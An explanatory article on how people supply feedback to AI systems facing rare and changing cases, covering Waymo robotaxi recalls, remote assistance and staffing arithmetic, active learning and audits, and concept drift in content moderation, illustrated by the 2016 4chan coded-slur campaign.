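# Human feedback for AI systems facing rare and changing cases: self-driving cars and content moderation

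## Why rare and changing cases need people

A human-in-the-loop system is an AI system that regularly uses people's judgments in its decisions, its training or both. Developers use this arrangement because systems that learn from examples do worst on situations that were rare in the training data or have changed since the data was collected. Rare situations are the main problem for self-driving cars, while changing ones are a bigger problem in content moderation, the work of deciding which posts may stay on a platform. In both fields, people find failures, answer questions while the system runs, supply corrected answers for retraining and check whether the correction worked.

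### An officer at a red light, and a company's name

When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, a driverless car should go, because the officer's directions override the light. In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued a recall over intersections where people direct the traffic. The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet.

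Engineers call a situation like this an edge case, meaning that it is rare in the training data and the model may therefore handle it badly. Drivers may still meet it often. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police direct traffic by hand fairly often. The variations cause the problems. The car may lose sight of the officer, or the person waving it through the red light may not be an officer. The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. *RoboTron-Sim* (2025), a paper on simulated training data for driving, describes these situations as often rare combinations of surroundings, odd behaviour by other road users and temporary conditions.

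The moderation case began on 22 September 2016, when a thread on /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan, urged users to replace racial slurs with the names of technology companies. Google had just announced machine-learning tools against trolling, and the organisers wanted to sabotage them. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a measurement study of the board, found that "google" appeared there at more than five times its normal rate that day. In *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017) describe the code, in which "Googles" meant African Americans and "Bings" meant Asian people.

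The same post complaining about "googles" could thus be harmless on Wednesday and a racist attack on Thursday. This is concept drift, in which the right answer for the same input changes. It is one form of distribution shift, which covers any difference between a model's training data and the data it now receives. A robotaxi company that enters a new city usually faces distribution shift without concept drift, because the streets and local habits differ but an officer's raised hand still means stop. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars kept encountering unexpected situations as the service spread to 15 US cities.

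The obvious response to the new slur is to flag every post containing "google". How well this works depends on precision, the share of flagged posts that are actually abusive. If ordinary mentions on /pol/ held steady on 22 September and all the extra ones were coded abuse, the filter's precision there would have been 80%. Some of the extra mentions were surely talk about the campaign itself, so the real figure would be lower. On Twitter the same filter would have been close to useless. On the campaign's busiest day there, its most popular hashtag appeared in 5 of the 3 million tweets the researchers sampled. If one tweet in a thousand mentioned Google for ordinary reasons, the filter would flag about 3,000 tweets to catch those five, a precision under 0.2%. Even with ten times as many coded tweets, precision would stay under 2%.

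### Scarce examples and moving answers

The two cases call for different kinds of help. At the intersection, the developer lacks examples, but a correction made once stays useful because the officer's signal will usually mean the same thing next year. On the forum, examples were plentiful within hours, but earlier labels had become wrong.

Moderation researchers describe the second problem similarly. *HALTT* (2026), which builds a dictionary of hateful terms over time, notes that classifiers lose accuracy when hateful users repurpose benign words, and that most hate speech datasets cover only one to four years. Because "snowflake" still has its weather meaning, banning the word would remove harmless posts, while ignoring it would miss hateful ones. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate reclaimed slurs, observes that youth slang can "drift faster than the systems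 interpreting them are updated". Adding a definition to the model's instructions does not solve this, because the definition does not change with usage either. A platform can also change its content rules, which changes the correct decision even when the language stays the same.

How badly a system copes depends a good deal on what kind of system it is. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, collected Chinese words that look harmless but have acquired a toxic use, such as "Android" for a person of supposedly low status. They then ran 490 toxic sentences containing such words through several detectors:

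| Detector | Share of the toxic sentences caught |
|---|---|
| Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-scoring service | 5.9% |
| Four commercial services from Baidu, Tencent and Aliyun | 0% to 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small general language model | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, a recent large model | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training to look up unfamiliar terms by web search | 92.9% |

The result in the last row weakens any claim that only human reviewers can keep up with slang, because a model that can search can pick up a new meaning without being retrained. But Cui and colleagues admitted a word to their list only if search results already showed its toxic sense, which means somebody had already noticed the new use and written it down. A model has little to look up in the first hours of a campaign like the one in 2016, so it has to guess from context.

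### The arithmetic of rarity

Some driving situations are rare even for a large fleet. Waymo (2026) reported in March that its cars drive over 4 million miles a week, or about 208 million miles a year. At that rate, a situation that occurs once per 10 million miles comes up about 21 times a year across the fleet, and one that occurs once per 100 million miles comes up about twice.

Twenty-one examples is not much to work with. Spread evenly over 15 cities, they come to between one and two per city, and they will differ in light, weather, road layout and what other drivers do. Waymo's whole history would supply only about 27 encounters, based on the 270 million driverless miles it reported through the end of June (Waymo, 2026). An individual driver is unlikely to have met even one. Waymo equates 170 million miles with 200 human lifetimes of driving, so one encounter per 10 million miles is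 about one every twelve lifetimes.

Taken together, though, rare situations come up regularly. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which presents a Waymo dataset of difficult driving, reports that automatic searching kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the data, and that human review cut this to about 0.03%. If the weekly 4 million miles contain the same share of long-tail driving, they include about 1,200 miles of it.

That share depends heavily on the cut-off. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) ranks the types of scenario in an established dataset by frequency and sets the cut-off at 80% of the total. All night driving then belongs to the long tail, because 88% of the scenarios take place by day. The two papers use "long tail" for cases that differ in frequency by a factor of several hundred, so a claim that a system "handles the long tail" means little unless the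 cut-off is given.

### Why learning slows in the tail

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that collecting more examples through more driving is a very slow way to improve on rare cases. They write for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and base their argument on a small artificial learning problem.

Nine inputs in ten belong to one common type. This type has two equally correct answers, and the data shows one at random, much as a driver may pass an obstacle on either side. The remaining tenth consists of many rare types, each with a single right answer. The i-th most frequent of these appears with probability proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1 and a smaller β means a heavier tail. A network with one hidden layer learns from one example at a time.

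Consider a rare type with probability p. Each time it appears, it pushes the network's weights in the right direction, so after T training steps the useful push is roughly pT. The common examples push as well, now one way and now the other, because their labels are random. Those pushes mostly cancel and leave a residue of about √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The network learns the rare type reliably only once the useful push outgrows the residue:

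pT ≳ √(T/d), and therefore T ≳ 1/(d·p²)

A type half as common needs four times as much training. To turn this into a statement about the whole tail, let ε be the combined probability of all types still too rare for the network to have learned. Under the assumed distribution, p at the edge of the learned region is proportional to ε^(β/(β−1)). Substituting gives

ε ∝ T^(−(β−1)/2β)

With β = 2, the exponent is 1/4, so halving ε takes 2⁴ = 16 times as much training. With β = 1.25, the exponent is 0.1, so halving ε takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much.

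The error ε is the share of encounters that belong to types the network has not learned. It does not measure the crash rate or how dangerous the unlearned types are. T counts training steps, which equal the amount of data only if every step uses a fresh example. The factor of 1,000 also depends on the noise assumption. If a fixed number of sightings were enough to learn a type, T would grow as 1/p, the exponent for β = 1.25 would double to 0.2, and halving ε would require 2⁵ = 32 times the data. The heavy tail alone accounts for this factor of 32, and the ambiguous common cases account for the rest of the 1,000.

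Mobileye published its own analysis alongside a description of the in-house tool it offers as the remedy. It did not measure β on road data; the value of 1.25 reproduces the slow improvement that the company attributes to large language models. The company conjectures, but does not prove, that deeper networks would do worse. The figure of 1,000 deserves little weight as a forecast of how much data a real car needs. The direction of the argument is more robust. In this model, the training required grows as 1/p², so making a rare type 100 times more frequent in the training data cuts the required training 10,000-fold, as long as the type remains a small part of the data.

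Concentrating on chosen cases also corrects a fault in the usual training target, average error. *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), a companion post by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, gives the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road. Such scenes are so rare that a model could fail on every one and its average error would hardly change.

A person may not have to choose the cases. Mobileye assigns the search to an AI agent, which proposes a description of a failure, retrieves similar scenes and tests whether the failure repeats. People still seem to add something at this stage, since human reviewers discarded seven in ten of the automatic picks for Waymo's dataset. The stronger reason to involve people is that a recording of a car hesitating in front of an officer does not show what the car should have done, and someone or something reliable has to supply that answer.

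### The loop and its timescales

The work repeats the same steps in order. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates for driving, and several steps have to go faster in moderation.

| Step | What happens | Time it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Find | People or software pick out a failure or a new pattern | Minutes to weeks |
| Advise | A person answers a question about the case in progress | Seconds |
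| Correct | A person records what the system should have done | Hours to days |
| Retrain | Engineers update the model with the corrected examples | Days to weeks |
| Test | Engineers compare the new version with the old | Days to weeks |
| Release | The new version reaches the cars or the platform | Hours to weeks |
| Watch | People check whether the failure comes back | Months |

Advice is the only step that has to happen within seconds, because the car is standing in traffic. Watching takes the longest, because ten encounters take nearly six months at one every two and a half weeks.

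In one documented case, the middle steps took 44 days. On 22 September 2025, Waymo's monitoring found a car moving off again beside a school bus that still had its lights flashing or stop arm out, and the company released corrected software on 5 November, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A company can shorten the exposure by restricting the service until a fix is ready. When Waymo's cars proved liable to drive into standing water on faster roads, the company tightened the weather limits on where they operate. NHTSA recorded that the restriction had reached every affected car by 20 April 2026, while the remedy was still in development.

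Taking 44 days to make a correction, as Waymo did, is tolerable for school buses because the rule about stopping for them will not have changed. But the burst of coded abuse on /pol/ had died down by 26 September, four days after it began. A correction that took 44 days would have arrived almost six weeks after that. It would have missed the campaign, though it would still have been of some use because the substitute words stayed in the board's vocabulary.

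A person in the loop may decide a case now or teach the model for later. In the first job, a distant helper tells the waiting car that the officer is waving it through (remote assistance), or a moderator removes a post. This settles the single case but doesn't change the model. In the second, a person labels a recording or a post so that the next version gets similar cases right. One judgment can serve both purposes if somebody saves it and uses it for training, but the two jobs have different demands. The helper must answer within seconds, and a mistake affects one intersection. The labeller has time to replay the scene and consult a colleague, and needs that time because training on a mistaken label can spread the error to every car in the fleet.

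## Finding the rare driving cases a person should see

Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles each week, which takes 200,000 hours at an average of 20 miles per hour. Watching the recordings once would keep 5,000 people busy full time. Fleet operators therefore have software search the logs first, and people see only the moments that set off an alarm, which engineers call a trigger. It makes sense to run several triggers at once because each misses things that another may catch.

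### Takeovers and hard braking

A takeover is the most direct trigger for review, because somebody watching the road decided that the car should not continue as it was. But drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to errors, such as stopping for coffee, and they sometimes fail to take over when they should, because supervising a car that nearly always drives well is dull. A driverless robotaxi has nobody at the wheel to take over. When a takeover does happen, the recording also shows what the driver did instead, which makes it useful for training.

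Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that supervision can hide problems, because people may "unconsciously smooth over" unfamiliar situations. If a careful safety driver takes the wheel before a confusing junction, there is no record of what the car would have done. Waymo has an interest in this argument, since some of its competitors collect most of their miles with a person at the wheel, but the effect it describes is plausible.

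Software can detect hard braking without a driver's report, from either strong deceleration or high jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. This catches hazards that the car detected late and other drivers who cut in. Many of the alarms are correct emergency stops, which a reviewer can dismiss quickly. The bigger weakness is that the car has to react to trigger an alarm, so this method misses a car that rolls smoothly past a stopped school bus with its lights flashing.

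### Uncertainty and disagreement between models

Active learning means choosing which unlabelled examples to send to people so that each label teaches the model most. The simplest version picks the examples on which the model is least certain. Suppose a model outputs a probability p that a figure at the roadside is a police officer directing traffic. Its uncertainty, measured in bits, is the entropy

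H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it peaks at 1 bit when p is 0.5.

High entropy can come from noise. If the figure is four pixels wide in fog, nobody can tell what it is, and a labeller would only be guessing. It can also come from ignorance, when the picture is clear enough but the model has seen too few officers. To separate the two, engineers train several models on the same task from different starting points. They then calculate how much these models, together called an ensemble, disagree:

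D = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

Here M is the number of models, pₘ is the output of model m, and p̄ is the average output. The formula subtracts the models' individual uncertainty from the uncertainty of the average output. The remainder, D, comes from differences between the models' outputs. Statisticians call it the mutual information.

| Outputs of three models | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Disagreement |
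|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.10, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The outputs 0.95, 0.10 and 0.50 average 0.517, which has an entropy of 0.999 bits. Their individual entropies are 0.286, 0.469 and 1.000 bits, which average 0.585. Subtracting this average from 0.999 leaves 0.414 bits of disagreement.

Ranking by entropy alone would treat this image like the one on which all three models output 0.5, but ranking by disagreement puts it well ahead. One model gives a probability near 1 that the figure is an officer and another gives a probability near 0, so a label will correct one of them. When all three output 0.5, the more likely explanation is that the image contains too little information. That inference depends on the models being varied, since models trained on the same few officers can all be uncertain because they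 lack training examples.

The chipmaker NVIDIA tried the method on a large scale in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020). The team used an ensemble of eight object detectors to choose 19,000 images from 2 million taken at night, and experts chose another 19,000 by hand. Training on the ensemble's images improved the detection score for bicycles by 5.9%, compared with 1.4% for the experts' images.

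However, the ensemble had selected half of the test images. On test images that the experts had chosen, the improvement was 3.2% against 2.3%, and for pedestrians the two methods were about equal. The experts had also picked long runs of similar frames from the same video, which weakened their selection. An ensemble can do the same, because neighbouring frames get similar scores. In a smaller test, requiring the chosen images to differ from one another raised the detection score by up to about one point.

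The trial also gave some evidence that training on selected images can work better than training on more images. A detector trained on 402,000 distinct images, with difficult ones repeated, scored 73.2, while one trained on all 850,000 scored 69.0. This fits Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's explanation for slow progress on rare cases. The selected images cost more to label, though, because they contained more objects (29% more than a random selection when the researchers ranked images by disagreement).

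Comparing the outputs of different kinds of models can also reveal images worth labelling. *AIDE* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2024) used a captioning model to describe each image, then checked the description against the output of the car's object detector. If the caption mentioned a stroller that the detector had not found, for example, the image became a candidate for labelling. This method can catch objects that the detector confidently misses, because the captioning model was trained on different data. Liang and colleagues also automated most of the later steps but still recommended human oversight.

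### Silent comparison with the driver

A developer can run a new driving model in the background while a person drives, which engineers often call shadow mode. The model receives the car's sensor data and plans a path but does not control the car. Software records the moments when the planned path differs from the one the driver took. This catches mistakes that the car never carries out, such as a plan to drive on when the driver stopped for an officer.

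Many of the departures are false alarms, because the driver's path is often only one of several safe ones. This makes the alarm threshold hard to set. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several models on recordings of difficult situations, and the best model's path was still 1.56 metres from the human driver's on average over five seconds. An alarm set at one metre would go off often in such scenes, but one set at five metres would miss a car that stopped two metres too far into a crosswalk.

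The comparison also misses cases in which the driver and the model make the same mistake. When they disagree, it cannot show what would have happened if the car had followed the model's plan, because the other road users in the recording reacted to the driver.

### Automated evaluators and public reports

An evaluator is a model that reviews recorded driving and grades it. It has more time than the model in the car and can see how the scene turned out. Waymo says its evaluator, the Critic, examines the millions of miles its cars drive each week and tens of billions of simulated miles. The Critic looks for faults ranging from broken traffic laws to uncomfortable braking, and engineers concentrate on the most complex cases.

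Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company uses the results, in a cycle that it calls a flywheel:

1. The Critic flags poor driving in the logs.
2. Waymo generates a better alternative for each event and trains the driving model on it.
3. The new version drives in simulation, and the Critic checks whether the fault has gone.
4. Waymo releases the version only if its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

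People have a small role in this account, and the Critic both finds the fault and approves the repair. Waymo warns that without a good critic the driving model risks "grading its own homework". But it builds the driving model, the simulator and the Critic on the same underlying model, so all three could share a weakness. If that model represents a hand signal badly, the car may misread the signal and the Critic may miss the error. Waymo does not draw this conclusion. Hindsight and separate training should reduce the danger, but neither post gives a figure for how many faults the Critic misses.

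The robotaxi developer Motional has given more detail about its own filter. Its vice president of autonomy technology, Kannan (2026), in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, presented a dataset of rare situations that the company built with the University of California, Los Angeles. Combining that account with the joint paper by Huang and colleagues gives roughly this reduction:

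| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Logs of human driving | 10,000 hours |
| 30-second clips after the engineers' first filter | Over 100,000, or about 830 hours |
| Clips to which the AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro gave at least 5 out of 10 | About 24,500, or 200 hours |
| Clips that people confirmed as long-tail cases, trimmed to 20 seconds | 20,000, or 105 hours |

The figure of 24,500 follows from the reported rate at which people confirmed the model's picks, 81.72%. For Waymo's dataset, three in ten survived human review. The higher rate doesn't by itself mean a better filter, because it measures precision, which a stricter filter can raise while losing more of the real cases. People reviewed only clips with a score of 5 or more, so the rate doesn't measure how many good cases scored lower.

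Some of them will have scored lower by design. The instructions to Gemini reserved scores of 5 and above for clips in which something unusual changed how the car drove. A clip of a car driving past a mattress in the road without reacting would get a 3 or a 4. This rule is sensible for collecting examples of people handling difficult situations well, but it would be a poor way to find an automated car's failures, because the car often fails by not reacting.

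The explanations that Gemini wrote for each clip have a related problem. Gemini was instructed to treat the recorded path as correct and, if the images seemed to conflict with it, to interpret the scene so that the path made sense. If the human driver had overlooked a hazard, the draft explanation could justify ignoring it, and a reviewer would have to catch the mistake. Reviewers agreed with 84.69% of the draft explanations of driving decisions and corrected or removed the rest.

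Riders and residents notice problems that onboard measurements don't cover. A car that blocks a driveway for ten minutes may have braked gently and broken no rule in its software, but the resident who can't get out will complain. Waymo lists feedback from riders and communities as an input to its flywheel. These reports arrive late, and mostly from places where people are watching and care enough to write. Passengers also won't report what they don't notice, such as the car passing a school bus while they look at a phone.

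### Rare, surprising and dangerous cases

The triggers together can still produce more cases than people have time for, so someone has to rank them. Two obvious choices are to start with the rarest cases or with those that a model predicted worst. Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, tested how well such rankings agree on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They ranked the recorded movements of road users by three measures:

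- **Prediction error** is the distance between where the road user ended up and the closest of a standard model's guesses.
- **Collision risk** is the speed at which two road users approach each other divided by the distance between them, at its highest point. A car 20 metres away and closing at 10 metres per second scores 0.5, which means a collision in two seconds.
- **Complexity of motion** combines the highest jerk with the fastest turn.

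Rao and colleagues then compared the top 5% on each list. Of the movements in the top 5% for prediction error or collision risk, only 1.4% were in both. Just under 3% of each group was therefore also in the other, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A reviewer who checked the worst predictions would have found fewer of the dangerous moments than one who picked clips at random. The top 5% for complexity of motion overlapped a little more with the other two, sharing about 9% of its movements with prediction error and 11% with collision risk.

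Rarity has the same problem. Rao and colleagues note that a situation can be rare but easy to predict, or common and very dangerous. Ranking by collision risk alone doesn't work well either. They suspect that the top of that list includes a lot of steady tailgating, which is dangerous but predictable.

They also object that prediction error depends on the model, so a case that is hard for one model may be easy for another. This partly helps developers, who want to find what the current model gets wrong, but they have to redo the list after each release. It is probably best to give reviewers some cases from each list. The study can't settle what share should come from each, because it covers the movements of other road users and not the automated car's own mistakes.

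### From one failure to many like it

Once a reviewer has confirmed a failure, the developer needs to know how often it happens and needs more examples of it. Search by similarity can help with both. A neural network converts each image or clip in the logs into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its training gives similar scenes similar lists. The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings a and b is

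similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings equals 1 when they point in the same direction and is close to 0 when they have little in common. The search compares the embedding of the failure with those of the logged scenes and returns the scenes that score highest. Some networks place text and images in the same space, so an engineer can also type a description such as "police officer directing traffic".

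*SearchAD* (2026), a benchmark for this task, distinguishes searching for one particular object, such as the Eiffel Tower, from searching for everything in a category, such as all cats. Driving mostly needs the second kind of search, and some categories have very few examples. Voxel51's *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving* reports that each of the benchmark's 30 rarest categories appears in fewer than 250 of 344,966 labelled frames, or less than one in 1,300.

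A single picture can be a poor search query because it shows more than the problem of interest. A photograph of an officer at a red light may also show a wet road, shops and a bus, and the nearest matches may be other wet streets with buses. Liang and colleagues found that search by image was right 18.9% of the time and search by text up to 54.5%. At those rates, a person checks about five images to find a useful one with an image query and about two with a text query. But text search requires someone to describe the problem in words. A still frame may also not show what the officer is signalling, because a raised arm can look much the same whether it is waving cars on or holding them back.

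Mobileye's search agent, Meteor, uses the retrieved scenes to test an explanation for a failed detection. *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), the company's own account, gives the example of a car that failed to detect something lying in the road. Meteor proposes that the detector gives too little weight to small, low objects that blend into the surface, and it writes queries to find scenes of that kind. If the detector fails on many of the retrieved scenes, they become training examples. If it handles them well, the original failure must have had some other cause.

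Meteor looks for failures that recur and deliberately excludes "black swan" events, combinations so unusual that they will practically never repeat. That is reasonable for retraining, since a model can learn little from one example. But after a single serious failure, a person may still need to decide whether the cars should keep driving in those conditions.

Evidence from Huang and colleagues suggests that collecting many examples of one kind of case can be useful. Work zones made up a large share of their dataset. When they capped work zones at 20% of the training clips, their model's planning score fell from 73.1 to 68.1. The cap also reduced the total amount of training data, so they could not tell whether the score fell because of the smaller share of work zones or the smaller dataset.

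### Confident errors and random audits

A feedback loop can improve a model only on the cases its triggers catch. Suppose all three models in the earlier example give a probability of 0.99 that a figure is a construction worker, but it is an officer stopping traffic. The entropy is 0.08 bits and the disagreement is zero, so neither flags the scene. If the car drives on smoothly, there is no hard braking to flag it either, and an evaluator with the same weakness will pass it. Nobody sees or labels the scene, so the next version can repeat the error just as confidently. The number of flagged failures may still fall from month to month, because the company keeps fixing the ones it can see.

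The remedy is a random audit, in which people also review a sample of the clips that no trigger flagged. If every unflagged clip is equally likely to be selected, the sample gives an unbiased estimate of how much the triggers miss.

If the 0.03% share of rare cases from *WOD-E2E* holds for 20-second clips, a reviewer has to watch over 3,300 random clips on average, or more than 18 hours of video, to find one rare case. The car will have handled many of those cases correctly, so failures are even rarer.

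The audit takes longer when the triggers are good. If they already catch 80% of these situations, only about one unflagged clip in 16,700 contains one they missed, so each find takes 93 hours of viewing. Even if reviewers find nothing in n random clips, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. After 10,000 clips with no finds, that limit is 0.03%, which barely rules out the possibility that the triggers catch nothing. Showing that they catch at least 80% would take 50,000 clips with no finds, or about 280 hours of viewing.

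For a company with thousands of cars, 280 hours is manageable, at about seven weeks of one person's time. But a random audit can't practically find a particular kind of event that occurs once per 10 million miles, because at 20 miles per hour, each find would take about 500,000 hours of viewing on average.

Auditors can use their time better by sampling some kinds of clips more often than others. They might sample more clips from school zones, from junctions with people standing in the road, or from those that an evaluator scored just below its threshold. A clip that had ten times the usual chance of selection then counts for a tenth as much in the estimate. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every clip, even one that looks ordinary, has some chance of selection.

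## Asking a person for advice while the car is on the road

In remote assistance, a driverless car in difficulty sends a question to a person elsewhere, who answers while the car is still in the situation, whereas searching the logs finds a failure after it has happened. The car continues to drive itself, unlike in remote driving, where the person controls its movement directly.

Much of what is publicly known about this work comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, who sent questions to seven companies on 3 February 2026. The replies are the companies' own descriptions, written for a critic, and mostly state how the cars should behave. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the remote staff for Aurora's driverless trucks to dispatchers, who might advise a human driver about an unusual road closure. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects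 a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers because Waymo's staff, called agents, do not follow any car through its journey. They answer one question, then take the next from whichever car sends it.

### One request, step by step

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a request goes roughly like this:

1. The car meets an ambiguous scene and sends a question. It may do so even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra check.
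2. Software passes the question to a free agent who has qualified for that type of request.
3. The car stays in control while it waits, and goes on trying to resolve the question from its own sensor data.
4. The agent looks at the scene and sends an answer, on average within seconds of the request.
5. The car checks the answer against its current surroundings.
6. The car follows the advice, delays it or rejects it, and the agent returns to the pool.

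Most requests end at the third step. Waymo told Markey that the cars resolve "a vast majority" of them before an agent answers. For example, a van that was blocking the lane may have driven off.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the service to phoning a friend and includes a video of the last two steps. An agent suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road cleared, the car reversed to make room. The agent then suggested rejoining the road, and the car did so.

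### Advice, suggested paths and remote driving

Remote staff can influence a car to very different degrees. They have the least influence when they only supply a fact, such as whether the cabin is clean enough for the next passenger. They have more when they suggest a path, though the car still controls its own steering and braking. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes, so a delay or mistake directly affects the car's movement.

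The seven companies' letters describe these powers:

| Company | What its remote staff may do | Direct control of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the car's own | None |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | None |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | None |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | None |
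| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | A prompt to creep forward at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car a short way | Remote driving at up to 10 mph |

Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less.

Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the outer lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move a short distance onto the shoulder, at fixed steering angles. Waymo says that it does not use remote driving and that, as of February 2026, agents had used this tool only in training. But an agent who uses the tool controls the car's movement for those few metres, by deciding when it moves and along which fixed arc.

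When remote help fails, someone has to go to the car. In March 2026 a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance that was responding to a mass shooting. A police officer got in, switched off the automated system while talking to Waymo, and drove the car into a parking garage. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports Waymo's estimate that the episode lasted under three minutes.

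### Delay on the line

Waymo reported a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between a car and its US centres, and 250 milliseconds for its centres in the Philippines, where about half the agents work. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff regard such differences as a serious risk. Their report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

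During a 300-millisecond delay, a remotely driven car travels about 4 metres at 30 mph, but only 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph. The shorter distance is one reason to have such a limit, though Tesla did not disclose its actual delay.

A delay of a quarter of a second adds little to the several seconds a person needs to look at a scene and give advice. The car also brakes for a pedestrian without consulting anyone. Markey's office concedes that no research or federal standard has identified what length of delay is dangerous for remote assistance. Its stronger criticism is that some companies reported only average delays, which don't show the longest ones. May Mobility's usual delay was 100 to 140 milliseconds, but its worst was 500.

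Neither kind of figure includes the time a request spends waiting for an available agent. That wait depends on how many requests the cars send and how many agents are on duty.

### What 70 agents reveal

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars receive human help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that a raw count of requests is a poor measure of performance because the cars resolve most requests alone. That objection is fair, but Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the car's plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, though it would largely meet the objection.

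Waymo disclosed that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* treats the number as a clue to how often the cars need help, and the number does at least put an upper limit on that.

Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week. The cars drive about 4 million miles in that time, which leaves 10.6 seconds of an agent's time per mile. If an answer takes 30 seconds, the fleet can get at most one answer every 2.8 miles. The real rate must be lower, because agents spend some time idle and some of them handle collisions and calls from the police. It could be lower by a factor of two or fifty, and we can't tell which from the staffing figure.

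Waymo's count of agents also dates from February 2026, when the company served six cities. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that by September Waymo ran a commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas and was keeping its exact fleet sizes private. Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count of agents.

### How many people a fleet needs

The average number of busy agents is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the time each one takes:

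busy agents = N × r × s

On average, N × r × s agents are busy, where N is the number of cars on the road, r is the number of requests each car sends per hour, and s is the handling time in hours. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, then 3,000 × 1 × 30/3,600 = 25 agents are busy on average.

The rates are assumptions, since the companies don't publish any. Having all 3,000 cars on the road at once is also a demanding case, because 4 million miles a week at 20 miles per hour means about 1,200 cars are driving at an average moment.

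A company would need more than 25 people on duty, because requests arrive irregularly. With 35 agents working, Erlang C, the standard queueing formula for call centres, gives a 4% chance that all of them are busy when a request arrives. With 70 agents the chance is negligible, so Waymo's staffing looks generous under these assumptions.

The formula assumes that the cars send requests independently. That is reasonable for parked vans and odd roadworks, but a power cut or a flood affects hundreds of cars at once. If each car sends a request every ten minutes, it takes 150 agents to keep up.

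With only 70 agents, who can give 140 answers a minute, a queue forms. If a waiting car stands still and sends no more requests, the queue stops growing once requests slow to 140 a minute. Each of the 3,000 cars then sends a request every 3,000/140 = 21.4 minutes, driving for ten of those minutes and standing for the other 11.4.

| Driving time between requests | Agents needed to keep up | Time to an answer with 70 agents |
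|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 25 | 30 seconds |
| 20 minutes | 75 | 1.4 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 150 | 11.4 minutes |

In the last row, more than half the fleet is stopped in the road at any moment. A sixfold rise in requests has lengthened the time to an answer more than twentyfold. The company could bring that time under a minute by doubling the agents to 140, or to 1.4 minutes by halving the requests. Trained agents are hard to find on a Saturday evening, but software can quickly cut requests across the whole fleet.

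### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are taught to, but they sometimes also request confirmation from a human agent before crossing.

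In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some signals were dark by noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests began to far exceed their usual volume and answers slowed. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

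The filing reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of them, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Waymo noted that the count includes some stops with ordinary causes, such as a congested merge.

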